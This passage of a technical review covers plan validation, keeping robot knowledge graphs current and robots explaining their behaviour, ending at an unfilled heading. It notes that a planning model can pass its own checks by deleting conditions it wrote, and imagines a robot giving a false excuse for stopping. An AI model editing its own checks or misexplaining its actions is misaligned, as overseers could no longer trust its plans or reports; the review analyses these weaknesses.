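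Each figure is an average over 12 tasks, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. Gemini's 9-point gain from retrieval could therefore be partly due to chance, but the large gaps are too wide for chance to explain. The reference plans also slightly favour the model on the most open-ended task, the vegan meal, because Petruzzellis and colleagues wrote a new reference for each run to fit the model's approach.

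The plans are much longer than necessary. With the full system, Gemini's plans averaged about twice the minimum length and Phi-3's about three times. Gemini's plan for serving wine had 35 steps when 8 were enough. Repairs seem to be part of the cause, since Gemini's plans without the rest of the system were about 4% shorter than the reference plans, usually because they left out something essential. Each extra step takes a real robot more time and gives it another chance to drop something. Even in the simulator, the robot completed only about 95% of the steps in fully correct plans.

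### Planners built on newer models

*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-checking on simulated household chores with more recent models than Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3, which both date from 2024. Its system also keeps a graph of objects, relations and states, and simulates each plan on it. Unlike HVR, it repairs many errors without calling the language model. If the robot tries to grasp something that is too far away, the program inserts a navigation step. If the object is in a closed container, it inserts steps to go to the container and open it. It sends only errors with no obvious fix back to the model. HVR has a similar but more limited routine that adds missing navigation steps.

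The table shows the share of 100 instructions completed. Each instruction combined two to five chores, and one mistake anywhere counted as a failure.

| Model | Alone | With GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

Verification thus greatly helps at least two strong models from 2026. It now greatly helps small models too, probably because the program makes many of the repairs. A separate test on 100 single chores supports this explanation. Qwen3-4B completed 21.8% alone, 55.4% when it received error messages and had to fix the plan itself, 67.7% when only the program made repairs, and 88.8% with both. Qwen3-8B completed about 76% with either error messages or automatic repair, but the messages required 2.7 model calls per task instead of one.

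Other tests suggest that some new models need less help with planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 hard planning problems written in PDDL. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner, which solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers removed hints by replacing every meaningful name, such as "truck", with a random string. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models planning standard puzzles with and without a PDDL-based pipeline. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's score from 76.6% to 91.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 74.7% to 89.7%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% either way.

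GPT-5.6 Sol completed only a quarter of the household instructions, which is surprising given that Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve such hard puzzles. Thinking time may explain part of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some puzzles, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 16 seconds to plan a set of chores. Nobody has run both tests with the same model and the same limit on reasoning. A robot can't always wait for long reasoning, so fast models with a checker may remain the practical choice.

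Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 puzzles, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a validator to tell which plans were sound. The checker in *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), about 250 lines of Python, took only 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small on-board computer. When it screened the plans of a model with no other safeguards, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. On an outside benchmark with its own scoring, the checker made plans nearly four points more executable for models with three and seven billion parameters, but not for one with 14 billion. The share of plans that achieved their goal didn't change for any of these models.

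The evidence on retrieval is thinner. *UniPlan* (2026) divides recent planners into those that use a scene graph to find relevant facts and those that use it to check plans, and objects that both still leave the planning to a language model's implicit reasoning. GAVEL gives every set-up the same graph, so its results don't show whether retrieval helps. SAGE retrieves past plans instead of facts. The work covered here therefore doesn't test whether retrieval helps a 2026 model in a kitchen. The answer probably depends more on the size of the graph than on the model, since a kitchen's objects fit easily into a modern prompt and the outdoor scene graph of Ray and colleagues does not.

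### What a valid plan guarantees

When a plan passes HVR's validator, every step is possible according to the hand-written rules, provided that the graph is right. The plan can still be wrong if there are errors in the rules or the graph.

If someone puts the cup in the dishwasher after the graph recorded it on the countertop, the ten-step plan for serving wine still passes the rule check. The robot discovers the problem only when it reaches the countertop and the scene graph doesn't match the prediction, which is late but still useful.

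Even this second check can miss a perception error. If the camera software mistakes a bottle of vinegar for wine, the graph contains a wine bottle before the plan starts and the scene graph contains one afterwards. The prediction and the observation agree at every step, so the check doesn't detect that the robot is serving the guest vinegar.

Petruzzellis and colleagues did not test HVR with a damaged graph. Cornelio and Diab's perfect detection rate came from scene graphs built with the simulator's own object labels and states, so it shows that the rules work when perception is accurate. KLDrive became much less accurate when it had to build its own graph, and the same could happen to HVR in a real kitchen.

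The rules describe a simulator. In one of HVR's plans for frying an egg, the robot cracks the egg, sets the cracked egg on the countertop, and later picks it up to put it in the pan. The simulator permits this, and the plan counts as correct. GAVEL's rules leave out geometry, so a cup wedged behind a heavy pot counts as reachable if the robot is near it.

A valid plan can also fail to do what the person asked. Without retrieval, every step of Gemini's plans passed the validator after repair, yet seven of the 12 plans fell short of the reference. With retrieval, only 88% of the steps passed, but ten plans were complete. Petruzzellis and colleagues report a strong correlation between formal validity and correctness, which holds broadly across their set-ups but not between the two best ones. Their paper doesn't describe a step that turns the request into a formal goal for the validator to check.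 A robot that pours the wine but never brings the cup to the table breaks no atomic rule.

GAVEL, by contrast, uses a small language model, separate from the planner, to extract the goal from the instruction, and the program rejects any plan that leaves part of that goal unmet. The main weakness then becomes understanding the instruction. Of the 38 failures that remained in the main test of 500 instructions, 21 came from extracting the wrong objects, and only 5 from plans that the robot could not carry out.

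HVR's check on macro actions is much weaker than its check on atomic actions. People wrote the conditions for the atomic actions, but the number of possible macro actions is unlimited, so the language model that wrote the plan also writes their conditions. If the model omits the condition that pouring should leave wine in the cup, the check will not require any wine to be there.

When a macro plan fails its check, the model revises the conditions rather than the plan. In the wine example, suppose the model had listed "hand empty" as a condition for putting the cup on the table. The macro plan would fail because the bottle is still in the robot's hand, and the model could make it pass by deleting the condition. The hand-written rule for pick_up would still catch the mistake in the atomic actions, so only the check on atomic actions provides a guarantee.

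The figures fit this reading. With Gemini and retrieval, 100% of the macro steps passed before any correction, but only 16% of the blocks of atomic actions did. Petruzzellis and colleagues take the perfect score to mean that Gemini writes accurate conditions. It could equally mean that plans rarely violate the conditions when the same model writes both. Counting how many plans fail when a second model or a person writes the conditions would distinguish the two explanations.

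HVR's design copies macro actions from successful tasks into the ontology, where the same robot or others can reuse them. A condition that a language model guessed could therefore remain there after the task, beside facts that experts entered, much like the rules that Gemini extracted from driving videos for KnowVal. The HVR paper describes this library of macro actions but doesn't report an experiment on it.

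*DecoVer* addresses a related weakness in planners that have a language model write formal rules in a single attempt, a method its abstract calls brittle. It divides the knowledge into smaller parts and checks that the rules are well formed and can run. Those checks would catch a malformed condition but not necessarily a missing one. Bui and colleagues tried learning the rules from experience instead. A program compared the states in which each action had succeeded with those in which it had failed, and recovered 14 of the 16 hand-written rules for their simulated homes. Rules learned this way don't depend on the planner's assessment of its own plan, but a robot would have to make some mistakes to collect the data.

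To handle errors in the graph, *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) proposes storing a source and a confidence value with every triple, and checking plans against the ontology's rules before the robot receives them. In the wine example, a validator could use those values to flag that step 4 depends on a label to which the camera software gave only 60% confidence, and the robot could look at the bottle again before pouring.

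## L3M+P: keeping a robot's graph of the world up to date

HVR makes a fresh graph for every task, but a robot that serves the same household for months has to keep its graph between tasks and account for things people move when it isn't there to see. *L3M+P*, short for "Lifelong LLM+P" (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), describes a planner that keeps one knowledge graph across tasks and updates it from what people say and what the robot's sensors detect. In the older LLM+P, a language model translates a request into PDDL and a classical planner solves it, but someone has to describe the whole starting state each time. L3M+P takes the starting state from its graph.

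### From a remark to a changed graph

Every triple in the graph corresponds to one PDDL fact. It either relates two things, as in (red pen, placed at table, Alexander's table), or gives a property a value, as in (laundry light, light on, true). An update consists of a list of links to remove and a list of links to add:

new links = old links − removed links + added links

Agarwal and colleagues give the example "Gary went to Alexander's bedroom and placed the red pen on the table". The correct update removes the links that put Gary in Jessica's bedroom and the pen in Gary's hand, then adds links that put Gary in Alexander's bedroom and the pen on the table. The remark mentions neither Jessica's bedroom nor Gary's hand, so the language model has to work out which facts are no longer true.

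It can do so only if the prompt contains them. Picking names from a list, as HVR's model does, is difficult when someone says "the pen on Jerry's shelf" and the house has six pens. L3M+P has the model turn the phrase into a small query graph, with nodes for the pen, the shelf and Jerry. A search then compares these nodes with the stored ones, tries combinations of close matches, and keeps the combination that best fits the whole query, so it can find the one pen linked to Jerry's shelf even if several match the word "pen".

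The model receives the links around the matched nodes and writes its two lists. A program checks the lists against the PDDL domain for correct form and types, and returns any errors to the model until the update passes. Remarks can't add new objects, so "I bought a kettle" changes nothing until the robot sees the kettle. Sensor reports skip the check, and Agarwal and colleagues assume a perception system that already produces a scene graph, so a perception error would go straight into the graph.

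Checking form and types does little to prevent contradictions. If the model adds the pen's new location without removing the old one, the graph puts the pen in two places, though both triples are well formed. A rule that every movable object has exactly one location would catch this error. It would not catch one that Agarwal and colleagues report from a version without retrieval or checking. After being told that Jessica had turned off the laundry light, GPT-4o removed the link that placed the light in the laundry room and left the light recorded as on. The removal was well formed, and leaving the light recorded as on created no contradiction. When someone later asked the robot to turn off all the lights, its plan included turning off a light that was already off.

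### From the graph to a plan

When a request arrives, the same search retrieves the relevant links, which become the starting state of a PDDL problem. As in the system of Ray and colleagues, the language model writes only the goal and a planner finds the steps. The planner is reliable, but it makes the closed-world assumption, treating any fact missing from the starting state as false. If the goal is to have every light off and the search misses the link recording that the hall light is on, the planner treats that light as already off and doesn't switch it off. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of L3M+P's remaining failures to incomplete retrieval.

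The goal can also be wrong. In one of the paper's successful examples, a person asks for the red pen, but the printed goal refers to a bisque one. This is probably a mistake in the paper, because the plan does move the red pen. If the system did generate such a goal, though, it would pass the type check and give a valid plan for the wrong pen.

### Three days and a first-aid kit

In this invented example, the robot sees the first-aid kit on the bathroom shelf on Monday and stores the fact. On Tuesday Maria takes the kit to the garage while the robot is charging, and tells nobody. On Wednesday Tom cuts a finger in the kitchen and asks the robot to bring the kit. The search returns four links.

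| Retrieved fact | Recorded | True on Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|
| (first-aid kit, placed at shelf, bathroom shelf) | Monday | no |
| (bathroom shelf, in room, bathroom) | Monday | yes |
| (Tom, in room, kitchen) | Wednesday | yes |
| (robot, in room, hall) | Wednesday | yes |

The planner produces the obvious plan:

```
move(hall, bathroom)
pick_up(first-aid kit, bathroom shelf)
move(bathroom, kitchen)
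give(first-aid kit, Tom)
```

The first row is stale, but the prompt doesn't show this because L3M+P's triples have no dates. The plan is valid, so a plan checker like HVR's would approve it. L3M+P's own checker examines changes to the graph, and the graph had not changed. If Tom asks why the robot is heading for the bathroom, the robot can answer that its graph has the kit on the shelf there, which is a faithful explanation but sends Tom to the wrong room.

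A remark from Maria on Tuesday would have prevented the mistake. So would a look into the bathroom that evening, provided that the perception system records missing objects as well as visible ones. Otherwise the robot discovers the mistake at the second step. Once it deletes the false link, the graph has no location for the kit, so a planner can't plan to fetch it. The robot then needs a search routine or a guess about where kits are usually kept.

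### How accurate the graph stayed

Agarwal and colleagues first tested L3M+P in a text simulation of a household, in which people moved objects, used taps and lights, and gave the robot tasks. GPT-4o received a written description of every change. The table shows the share of updates that matched the true state and the share of plans that achieved the goal.

| Set-up | Correct updates | Successful plans |
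|---|---|---|
| Graph never updated | – | 67.5% |
| Whole graph in the prompt | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Whole graph, with checking | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary retrieval, with checking | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Graph search | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| Graph search, with checking (L3M+P) | 98.0% | 90.0% |

The paper doesn't report the number of updates or tasks. Every update score is a multiple of 0.5 and every plan score a multiple of 2.5, which would fit 200 updates and 40 tasks. If so, the last two rows differ by four updates and one plan, so the checker's benefit is clear only with ordinary retrieval, where it adds 15 points.

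In the baseline in the first row, a robot that ignored every change still succeeded on two thirds of the tasks, because most tasks didn't involve anything that had moved. Updating with 71.5% accuracy reduced the failure rate only from 32.5% to 27.5%, while L3M+P reduced it to 10%. L3M+P also used about two thirds fewer tokens per update than the whole-graph version, and planning from the retrieved links was on average 12.5 times as fast as planning from the full state.

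A wrong update stays in the graph until a later one happens to correct it. If each update is right with probability p, independently of the others, then n updates are all right with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to about one half after 34 updates if p is 98%, and after two if p is 71.5%. Agarwal and colleagues report only overall rates, so their results don't show whether the graph got worse as the simulation went on. Their run of a few hundred updates is also short compared with a year in a family home.

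The L3M+P paper also reports tests in AI2-THOR, the simulator that HVR uses, with 20 instances of each of five tasks. Objects moved, broke or got dirty again while the robot worked. One version of the system received remarks about these changes, while the other had to see them. The first completed 75% of tasks on average and the second 17%, though they were close on putting food in the fridge, at 65% and 55%. The gap shows how much the remarks helped. A stronger language model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes in recording remarks, but someone would still have to make the remarks.

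### Agents that act on old memories

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured the harm from outdated memory with a grid game in which a wrong step drops the player through a hole in the ice. Each agent had a memory with one line for each of the 64 squares, such as one saying that square (2,5) is safe. The game then changed about nine squares. The agent also received the full current grid as text, so its prompt contained both the correct facts and the outdated ones. In a third set-up, the model first compared the memory with the grid and removed the lines it judged stale. The figures are the share of 250 games that ended in a hole.

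| Model | No memory | Outdated memory | Memory after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

All four models did worse with outdated memory, though for Qwen the difference is small. GPT-4o's failed games lasted 8.5 steps on average, against 14.5 for its successful ones, which suggests that it walked straight to squares its memory listed as safe. Filtering removed most of the harm for GPT-4o and Claude, but every model fell least often with no memory. This is partly because the whole grid was visible, so memory added nothing, whereas a robot in the hall can't see the bathroom shelf. Filtering also depends on perception. When the grid was given as an image, GLM-5.1 missed nearly all the stale lines that it had found easily when the grid was given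 as text.

The same weakness appears in tests on physical robots, where the causes are harder to control. *Beyond the Remembered World* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a LYNX M20 robot searching for household objects that people might have moved, with six minutes and three inspections per trial. Under a last-seen rule, the robot went first to where it had last seen the object and searched from there, and it succeeded in 26.6% of 64 trials. With the paper's own system, EvolvingNav, which predicts from past sightings where the object is likely to be when the robot arrives, it succeeded in 48.4%. In simulation, EvolvingNav beat the last-seen rule by 22 points when people followed routines and by 7 when they moved things at random. When nothing moved, it did worse than the last-seen rule.

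### Putting dates on links

The simplest remedy is to store when each fact was recorded. A validity interval is more informative because it stores when the fact became true and when it stopped being true. EvolvingNav's records have such intervals, so when an object moves, the system closes one record and opens another without erasing the history. *RoboOS-NeXT* (2025), a system for teams of robots, keeps a similar history by logging every added, removed or moved object in a time-ordered list.

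Dates help only if the software uses them. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with text facts that had changed over the years, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the 468 test questions, because the old and new statements both name the cyclist. Sorting the top results by date put the current statement first 92.5% of the time, but the older statements were still in the prompt. When a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered from the results without seeing the dates, its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. When it could see the dates, its accuracy was 95.7%. Overwriting old statements gave 97.9% accuracy without any dates.

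Graphiti, a widely used tool that builds graphs with validity intervals, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as expired in Murshed's test, but its default search ignored the marks. The search ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions, and for 83.3% after Murshed made it prefer valid links. A PDDL planner does not use the dates either, so a program would have to drop the expired links before building the starting state.

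Overwriting depends on the software recognising that two statements concern the same thing. One overwriting method ranked the current fact first for 97.2% of questions when statements used full names, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone. The same problem arises in a household when people call one object "the mug", "my mug" and "the blue one".

For facts that change by the second, a query can exclude old records. In *SenseRAG* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a driving system's sample query asks for a traffic light's status at the current time, so a record from a minute ago would not match. Such a query would not help with the first-aid kit, because the robot's only record of it is from Monday. The date shows only that the record is two days old.

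### Confidence that falls with age

How worrying two days is depends on the object. The simplest model gives each object a typical stay L and sets the probability that it is still in place after time t to

P = e^(−t/L)

With a typical stay of ten days, the kit has an 82% chance of still being on the shelf on Wednesday. A mug with a typical stay of one day has a 14% chance. The robot should still try the bathroom first, and in this case it would still be wrong. But the estimate gives the robot a reason to ask Tom whether anyone has moved the kit, and to say the kit is "probably" there.

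Choosing L by category is often inaccurate. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, point out that a car at a traffic light will leave within seconds, while the same car in a parking space may stay for hours. They have a language model read a description of the scene and estimate the times by which a quarter and three quarters of comparable objects would have moved. These two estimates determine a curve for the probability that the object has moved, which is then adjusted using later sightings.

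Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, start from the recorded histories of objects that look similar, then learn the pattern of each individual object by counting how often it stays or moves. For example, if a mug starts with a typical stay of two days, their settings give it a score of 19.4 for staying and 12.6 for moving. The probability that it stays another day is then 19.4/32, or 61%. After ten daily sightings in the same place, the staying score is 29.4 and the probability is 70%. If the mug had moved every second day instead, the probability would be 58%.

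In 120 simulated sequences, this method predicted better than a filter with one shared rate for all objects. A hand-written table of typical stays (one to three days for mugs, years for sofas) did much worse than either. The shared-rate filter predicted better on a small set of real rooms, where objects changed places between nearly every visit and so had no regular pattern for the method to learn.

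### Looking, and then deleting

A robot can also check a fact before relying on it, but it can't check everything. If an object moves on average λ times a day and the robot looks every τ days, the stored location is out of date for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

An object that moves once in ten days on average is misplaced in the graph 37% of the time if the robot checks it every ten days, and 9% if it checks every two. In *Memory for Attention*, Ghosh (2026) uses an approximation of the formula behind these figures to derive that the number of checks should grow with the square root of the product of an object's importance and its rate of movement. An object that moves four times as often as an equally important one should therefore get twice as many checks. In a simulated fetching task, though, checking whatever had gone unchecked longest, weighted by importance, did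 as well as or better than a schedule based on each object's history, so a designer could reasonably start with that rule.

In *HSGNav*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much close inspection and deleting false records each help a robot find moved objects. A simulated robot searched for small objects that had changed surfaces since it last saw them. It found 57.1% of them when it inspected the remembered spot closely and deleted records that proved false, 50.0% without deletion, and 28.6% without close inspection. There were only 42 such searches, so the gap between the first two figures is three objects.

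Deletion mattered more as moves accumulated. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues moved the same objects three times in a row, in 51 sequences. After the first move, the robot found 82.4% of them with or without deletion. After the third, it found 78.4% with deletion and 60.8% without, because it kept following old records back to places it had already found empty.

Deleting a location too readily is worse than never deleting it. When Gao and colleagues ruled out a location as soon as the robot looked and failed to detect the object, the system's best guess was right 42.7% of the time, against 63.0% when it ignored the failed look. A look can fail even when the object is there, for example because a door is half closed. Their rule therefore lowers the belief according to how good the view was. If the robot is 80% sure the kit is in the bathroom but would spot it there only 60% of the time,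 an unsuccessful look lowers the belief to 62%. With a clear view and a 95% chance of spotting it, the belief drops to 17%. Deletion worked for Liao and colleagues probably because their robot first approached to within a metre and looked from several angles, though it was still wrong in about 13% of 212 checks.

Rules that delete records by age need a threshold, and any threshold will remove some objects too early or keep some after they have gone. When Canh and colleagues removed objects whose probability of being in place had fallen below 20%, 4.5% of the removals were premature by their measure, and 13.7% of departed objects stayed in the map. With a threshold of 50%, 8.5% of removals were premature and 1.9% of departed objects stayed. For a first-aid kit, a designer might prefer to keep a doubtful record and show its age, since the robot can still start its search at the old location.

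The robot also has to record what it finds in the graph. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a planner that enforces this. After an observation reveals something new, a program rejects the next plan unless it includes a step that updates the stored scene. In one example, the memory lists a Rubik's cube at the garage bench, but the robot finds the bench empty and the cube on the dining table. It records both facts, and when next asked for the cube, it goes straight to the table.

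## Explaining a robot's behaviour to the people around it

A robot with an up-to-date graph still has to explain itself to the people around it. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a corridor because its battery is low, but tells a visitor that a chair is in the way. The visitor may understand this false explanation and be satisfied with it. If the robot lists its battery voltage and motor states instead, the explanation is true, but the visitor may learn nothing from it. An explanation can therefore be understandable, satisfying or true of the robot without being all three. No study below measured all three.

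### From two plans to one comparison

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. "Why are you bringing tea?" may mean "Why tea and not cola?" A contrastive explanation gives the facts that differ between the two options.

*Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* describes how a program can find those facts. In its example, someone asks a robot for a drink without naming one. The planner finds a plan for bringing tea, with 6 tasks, a cost of 27 and a duration of 27 seconds, and one for bringing cola, with 8 tasks, a cost of 59 and a duration of 59 seconds. Rules compare the plans on each quality and store the results as triples, such as (bringing tea, is cheaper plan than, bringing cola). A plan counts as better only if it beats the other on every quality. If the tea were cheaper but slower to bring, the rules would rank neither plan above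 the other, and the robot would need another criterion or have to ask.

An algorithm called ACXON then collects the facts about both plans, drops those the plans share, and joins the rest with words such as "while". Its explanations have three levels of detail. Level 1 covers only the direct links between the two plans. Level 2 adds each plan's other links, such as the one to its cost, and level 3 also includes the values, such as a cost of 27.

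The resulting narratives match the graph but are tedious to read. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) therefore instruct a language model to make them shorter and simpler without changing the meaning. They use gpt-oss:20b, an open model that runs on a single graphics card. The table shows parts of their published example.

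| Fact | Narrative from the ontology | Language model's version |
|---|---|---|
| X wins on every quality | "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than…" | "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y." |
| Cost | "'Plan X cost' has value '0'; while 'Plan Y cost' has value '3'." | X "costs 0"; Y "costs 3" |
| Typical or not | "'Plan X' is classified by 'TypicalPlan'…", and likewise Y by "AtypicalPlan" | "Plan X is a typical plan; Plan Y is an atypical plan." |

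The symbolic part selects every fact here, and the language model only puts the facts into words.

### The inspection study

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory version of an industrial task, in which a person and a robot arm inspect the metal cases of 12 solid-state drives. The robot photographs a case, and a neural network classifies it as damaged or correct. If the network's confidence falls below a threshold, the robot leaves the case for the person. One operator completed the task 18 times, while the researchers varied the threshold and the order of the operator's actions.

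Each run has a duration, a number of inspections and a cost, which is the number of cases the robot was unsure about. The software labels each value typical or atypical by finding the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of the values. For example, if five runs lasted 28, 29, 30, 31 and 45 seconds, the interval must contain four of them, so it runs from 28 to 31 and the 45-second run is atypical. A run is typical only if all three of its values are.

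With 18 runs, the interval has to contain 13, so unless some durations are equal, five runs will always count as atypical, however similar all 18 are. An operator told that a run was atypical might reasonably suspect a fault, but the label doesn't imply one.

The 18 runs give 153 pairs. The table shows averages over these pairs before and after the language model rewrote the narratives.

| Level of detail | Words | Reading ease | Word similarity to the narrative |
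|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 → 18.7 | 87.0 → 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 741.7 → 104.7 | 67.6 → 80.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,788.6 → 131.8 | 48.2 → 84.6 | 0.79 |

At 150 words a minute, a robot would need 12 minutes to speak an average level 3 narrative and under a minute to speak the rewritten one. The narratives are probably so long because each run also has comparison links to the 17 others.

Reading ease is the Flesch score, which is higher for text with short sentences and short words. It is a reasonable proxy for clarity, but no one tested whether readers understood the explanations. The gains at levels 2 and 3 were statistically significant, but the small change at level 1 was not. One rewritten explanation scored −147, far below the −18 of the narrative it came from. It was 941 words long and included a long list of bullet points.

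The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The similarity score compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, leaving out common words such as "the". It ignores word order, so if the model wrongly wrote that Plan Y was cheaper, faster and better than Plan X, the score would be the same as for the correct sentence. The library function that the researchers used also ignores one-character words by default, so unless they changed that setting, a cost of 9 instead of 3 would not affect the score either. But replacing "faster" with the equally correct "quicker" would lower it.

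Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also read the explanations to look for unexpected formats or content, but they do not report how many facts were false or missing. Counting these would be fairly easy. The narrative consists of triples, so a program could extract each number and comparison from the rewritten text and check it against them.

They then tested one kind of interaction, a follow-up request for a shorter version. The average length fell from 110 to 63 words at level 2 and from 121 to 61 at level 3, with no significant change in reading ease. In the published example, the shorter version still labels Plan X typical but no longer mentions that Plan Y was atypical, which is probably the fact an operator would most want to hear. Users should also be able to ask for details that the summary left out, but they didn't test this. An explanation takes roughly 10 to 20 seconds to generate,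 which is slow for a conversation.

A correct rewording can still mislead if the rules behind it leave something out. Lowering the confidence threshold makes the robot refer fewer cases to the operator, so the run tends to have fewer inspections, a shorter duration and a lower cost. It would then count as the better run under the rules, even if the robot had passed several damaged cases, because none of these three qualities measures whether the inspection was right. Designers can add qualities to the ontology, and the number of missed defects would be a sensible one.

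### KG-Retailbot

Shops are a harder setting, because the people asking may know nothing about robots. *KG-Retailbot* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot for a robot that moves products around a test shop in Delft. The researchers built the chatbot's graph by importing standard robotics ontologies, then cut the resulting 147 nodes and 249 links by hand to a scheme of 34 nodes and 64 links. While the robot works, a program writes each task, its steps and their status into the graph.

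The chatbot uses Rasa, an open chatbot framework, and contains no large language model. A small trained classifier assigns each question to one of a fixed set of types and picks out the names in it. Each type has a prewritten query. For "Where could I find juice?", the classifier recognises a question about location and the product "juice". The query starts at the juice node, follows two links to a position, and puts the result into a ready-made sentence. For "What are you doing now?", the query finds the step whose status is "active".

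Unlike a language model, this design can't add invented details to an answer. When it makes a mistake, it has typically misread the question. Xu and colleagues measured this with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For question types, kappa was 0.73 for questions about products and 0.82 for questions about the robot's tasks. For the names in the question, it was about 0.9 in both cases.

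The question types listed for KG-Retailbot cover what, where and which, but not why. It can report that the robot is placing the tea in the basket, but it can't explain why the robot chose to do so.

### What 25 people remembered

The participants were 25 students and researchers with a background in robotics or electronics, not shoppers. The experiment simulated only the robot's messages, so participants never saw a robot move. Seven people read these messages in a terminal window, four used the chatbot, seven explored the graph in a browser, and seven used both the chatbot and the graph. The terminal group took only the test on tasks.

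One test covered the number, mass and coordinates of six products. The other covered which tasks the robot had carried out, in what order, and where the products ended up. Both test only a narrow kind of understanding, since someone could remember a product's coordinates without knowing what the robot will do next.

| Comparison | Scores (0 to 1) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Products: chatbot and graph against graph alone | 0.65 and 0.31 | 0.029 |
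| Products: chatbot alone against graph alone | not significant | 0.63 |
| Tasks: chatbot and graph against terminal | 0.72 and 0.39 | 0.011 |
| Tasks: all other pairs | not significant | about 0.5 on average |

A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant. According to the abstract, the graph and the chatbot each improved significantly on the terminal, but these tests show a significant improvement only for the two combined. The conclusion also reports that the combination beat the chatbot alone on product information, but gives no test result for that pair. With four people in the chatbot group, the experiment could hardly have detected such a difference.

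The combined group also had more time. Its members used the chatbot for ten minutes, like the chatbot group, and then explored the graph for five more. The extra time alone might have improved their memory. Xu and colleagues took people's preferences into account when assigning them to groups, so the assignment was not fully random.

The scoring complicates matters further. Xu and colleagues weighted the questions so that trivial ones would not count too much, using this formula:

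weight = 1 / (error rate + 0.05)

The formula gives a weight of 6.7 to a question that 10% of people got wrong and 1.05 to one that 90% got wrong. Easy questions therefore count for more, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Unweighted scores would show whether this affects the result.

An 18-item questionnaire measured satisfaction with the chatbot, and only the two groups that used the chatbot completed it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the overall score, which also draws on measures of the dialogues such as the number of repeated questions, was 0.59 with the graph and −1.03 without it (p = 0.0047). Both groups used the same chatbot, so the difference comes from seeing the graph or from the extra time, not from better answers. One item asked people to judge whether the chatbot's responses were accurate, but the study didn't count how many were correct.

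### HEXAR: one explainer for each part of the robot

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether a robot's explanations were true. The robot, a TIAGo that fetches things and delivers messages in a flat, has five parts to explain: the task planner, navigation, speech, a routine for asking people for help, and a pizza recommender. Each part has its own explainer, built with whatever method suits it. For instance, a language model reads the navigation logs, and a fixed template covers the one way speech can fail.

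The explainer for a robot that asks people for help uses a causal model to produce contrastive explanations. An invented example is "I didn't ask Maria because she was six metres away. If she had been within three metres, I would have asked." The program finds the condition that would have changed the outcome, and a language model rewords the explanation to sound more natural.

A selector chooses which explainer to use. If a part of the robot has failed or the plan is invalid, a rule picks the corresponding explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the wording of the question.

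The researchers set up 20 situations with a known cause, such as a robot that can't drive because it is plugged into its charger. With three versions of each task and three of each question, they collected 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same logs and values, and with a version that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the results.

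| Method | Named the true cause | Contained a false statement | True cause and nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |
| One language model with all the data | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |

Three of the paper's co-authors marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and they disagreed on about 1% of the judgements. Their marking is a much better check than word similarity because a person compared each explanation with what had happened to the robot.

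Merging all the explanations did no better overall than giving one model all the data. The merged explanations usually identified the cause but added false statements. For the robot on its charger, HEXAR correctly answered that charging disables autonomous navigation. The merged explanation gave the same cause but falsely added that the plan had also been wrong. Retrieving more material can therefore make an explanation worse, even when that material contains the correct answer.

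HEXAR's advantage depends on choosing the right explainer, which it did in 179 of 180 cases. The test made this choice easier, because the researchers designed each situation around one relevant part of the robot. If a robot got lost and also had a faulty plan, a single explainer might give only one of the reasons. In the one case where the selector chose wrongly, the robot replied that it didn't have enough information, which is a fairly harmless failure.

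HEXAR doesn't use a knowledge graph, but it could include one. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest that their ontology could serve as one module in such a system, where it would presumably answer questions about how plans compare.

### When the robot refuses

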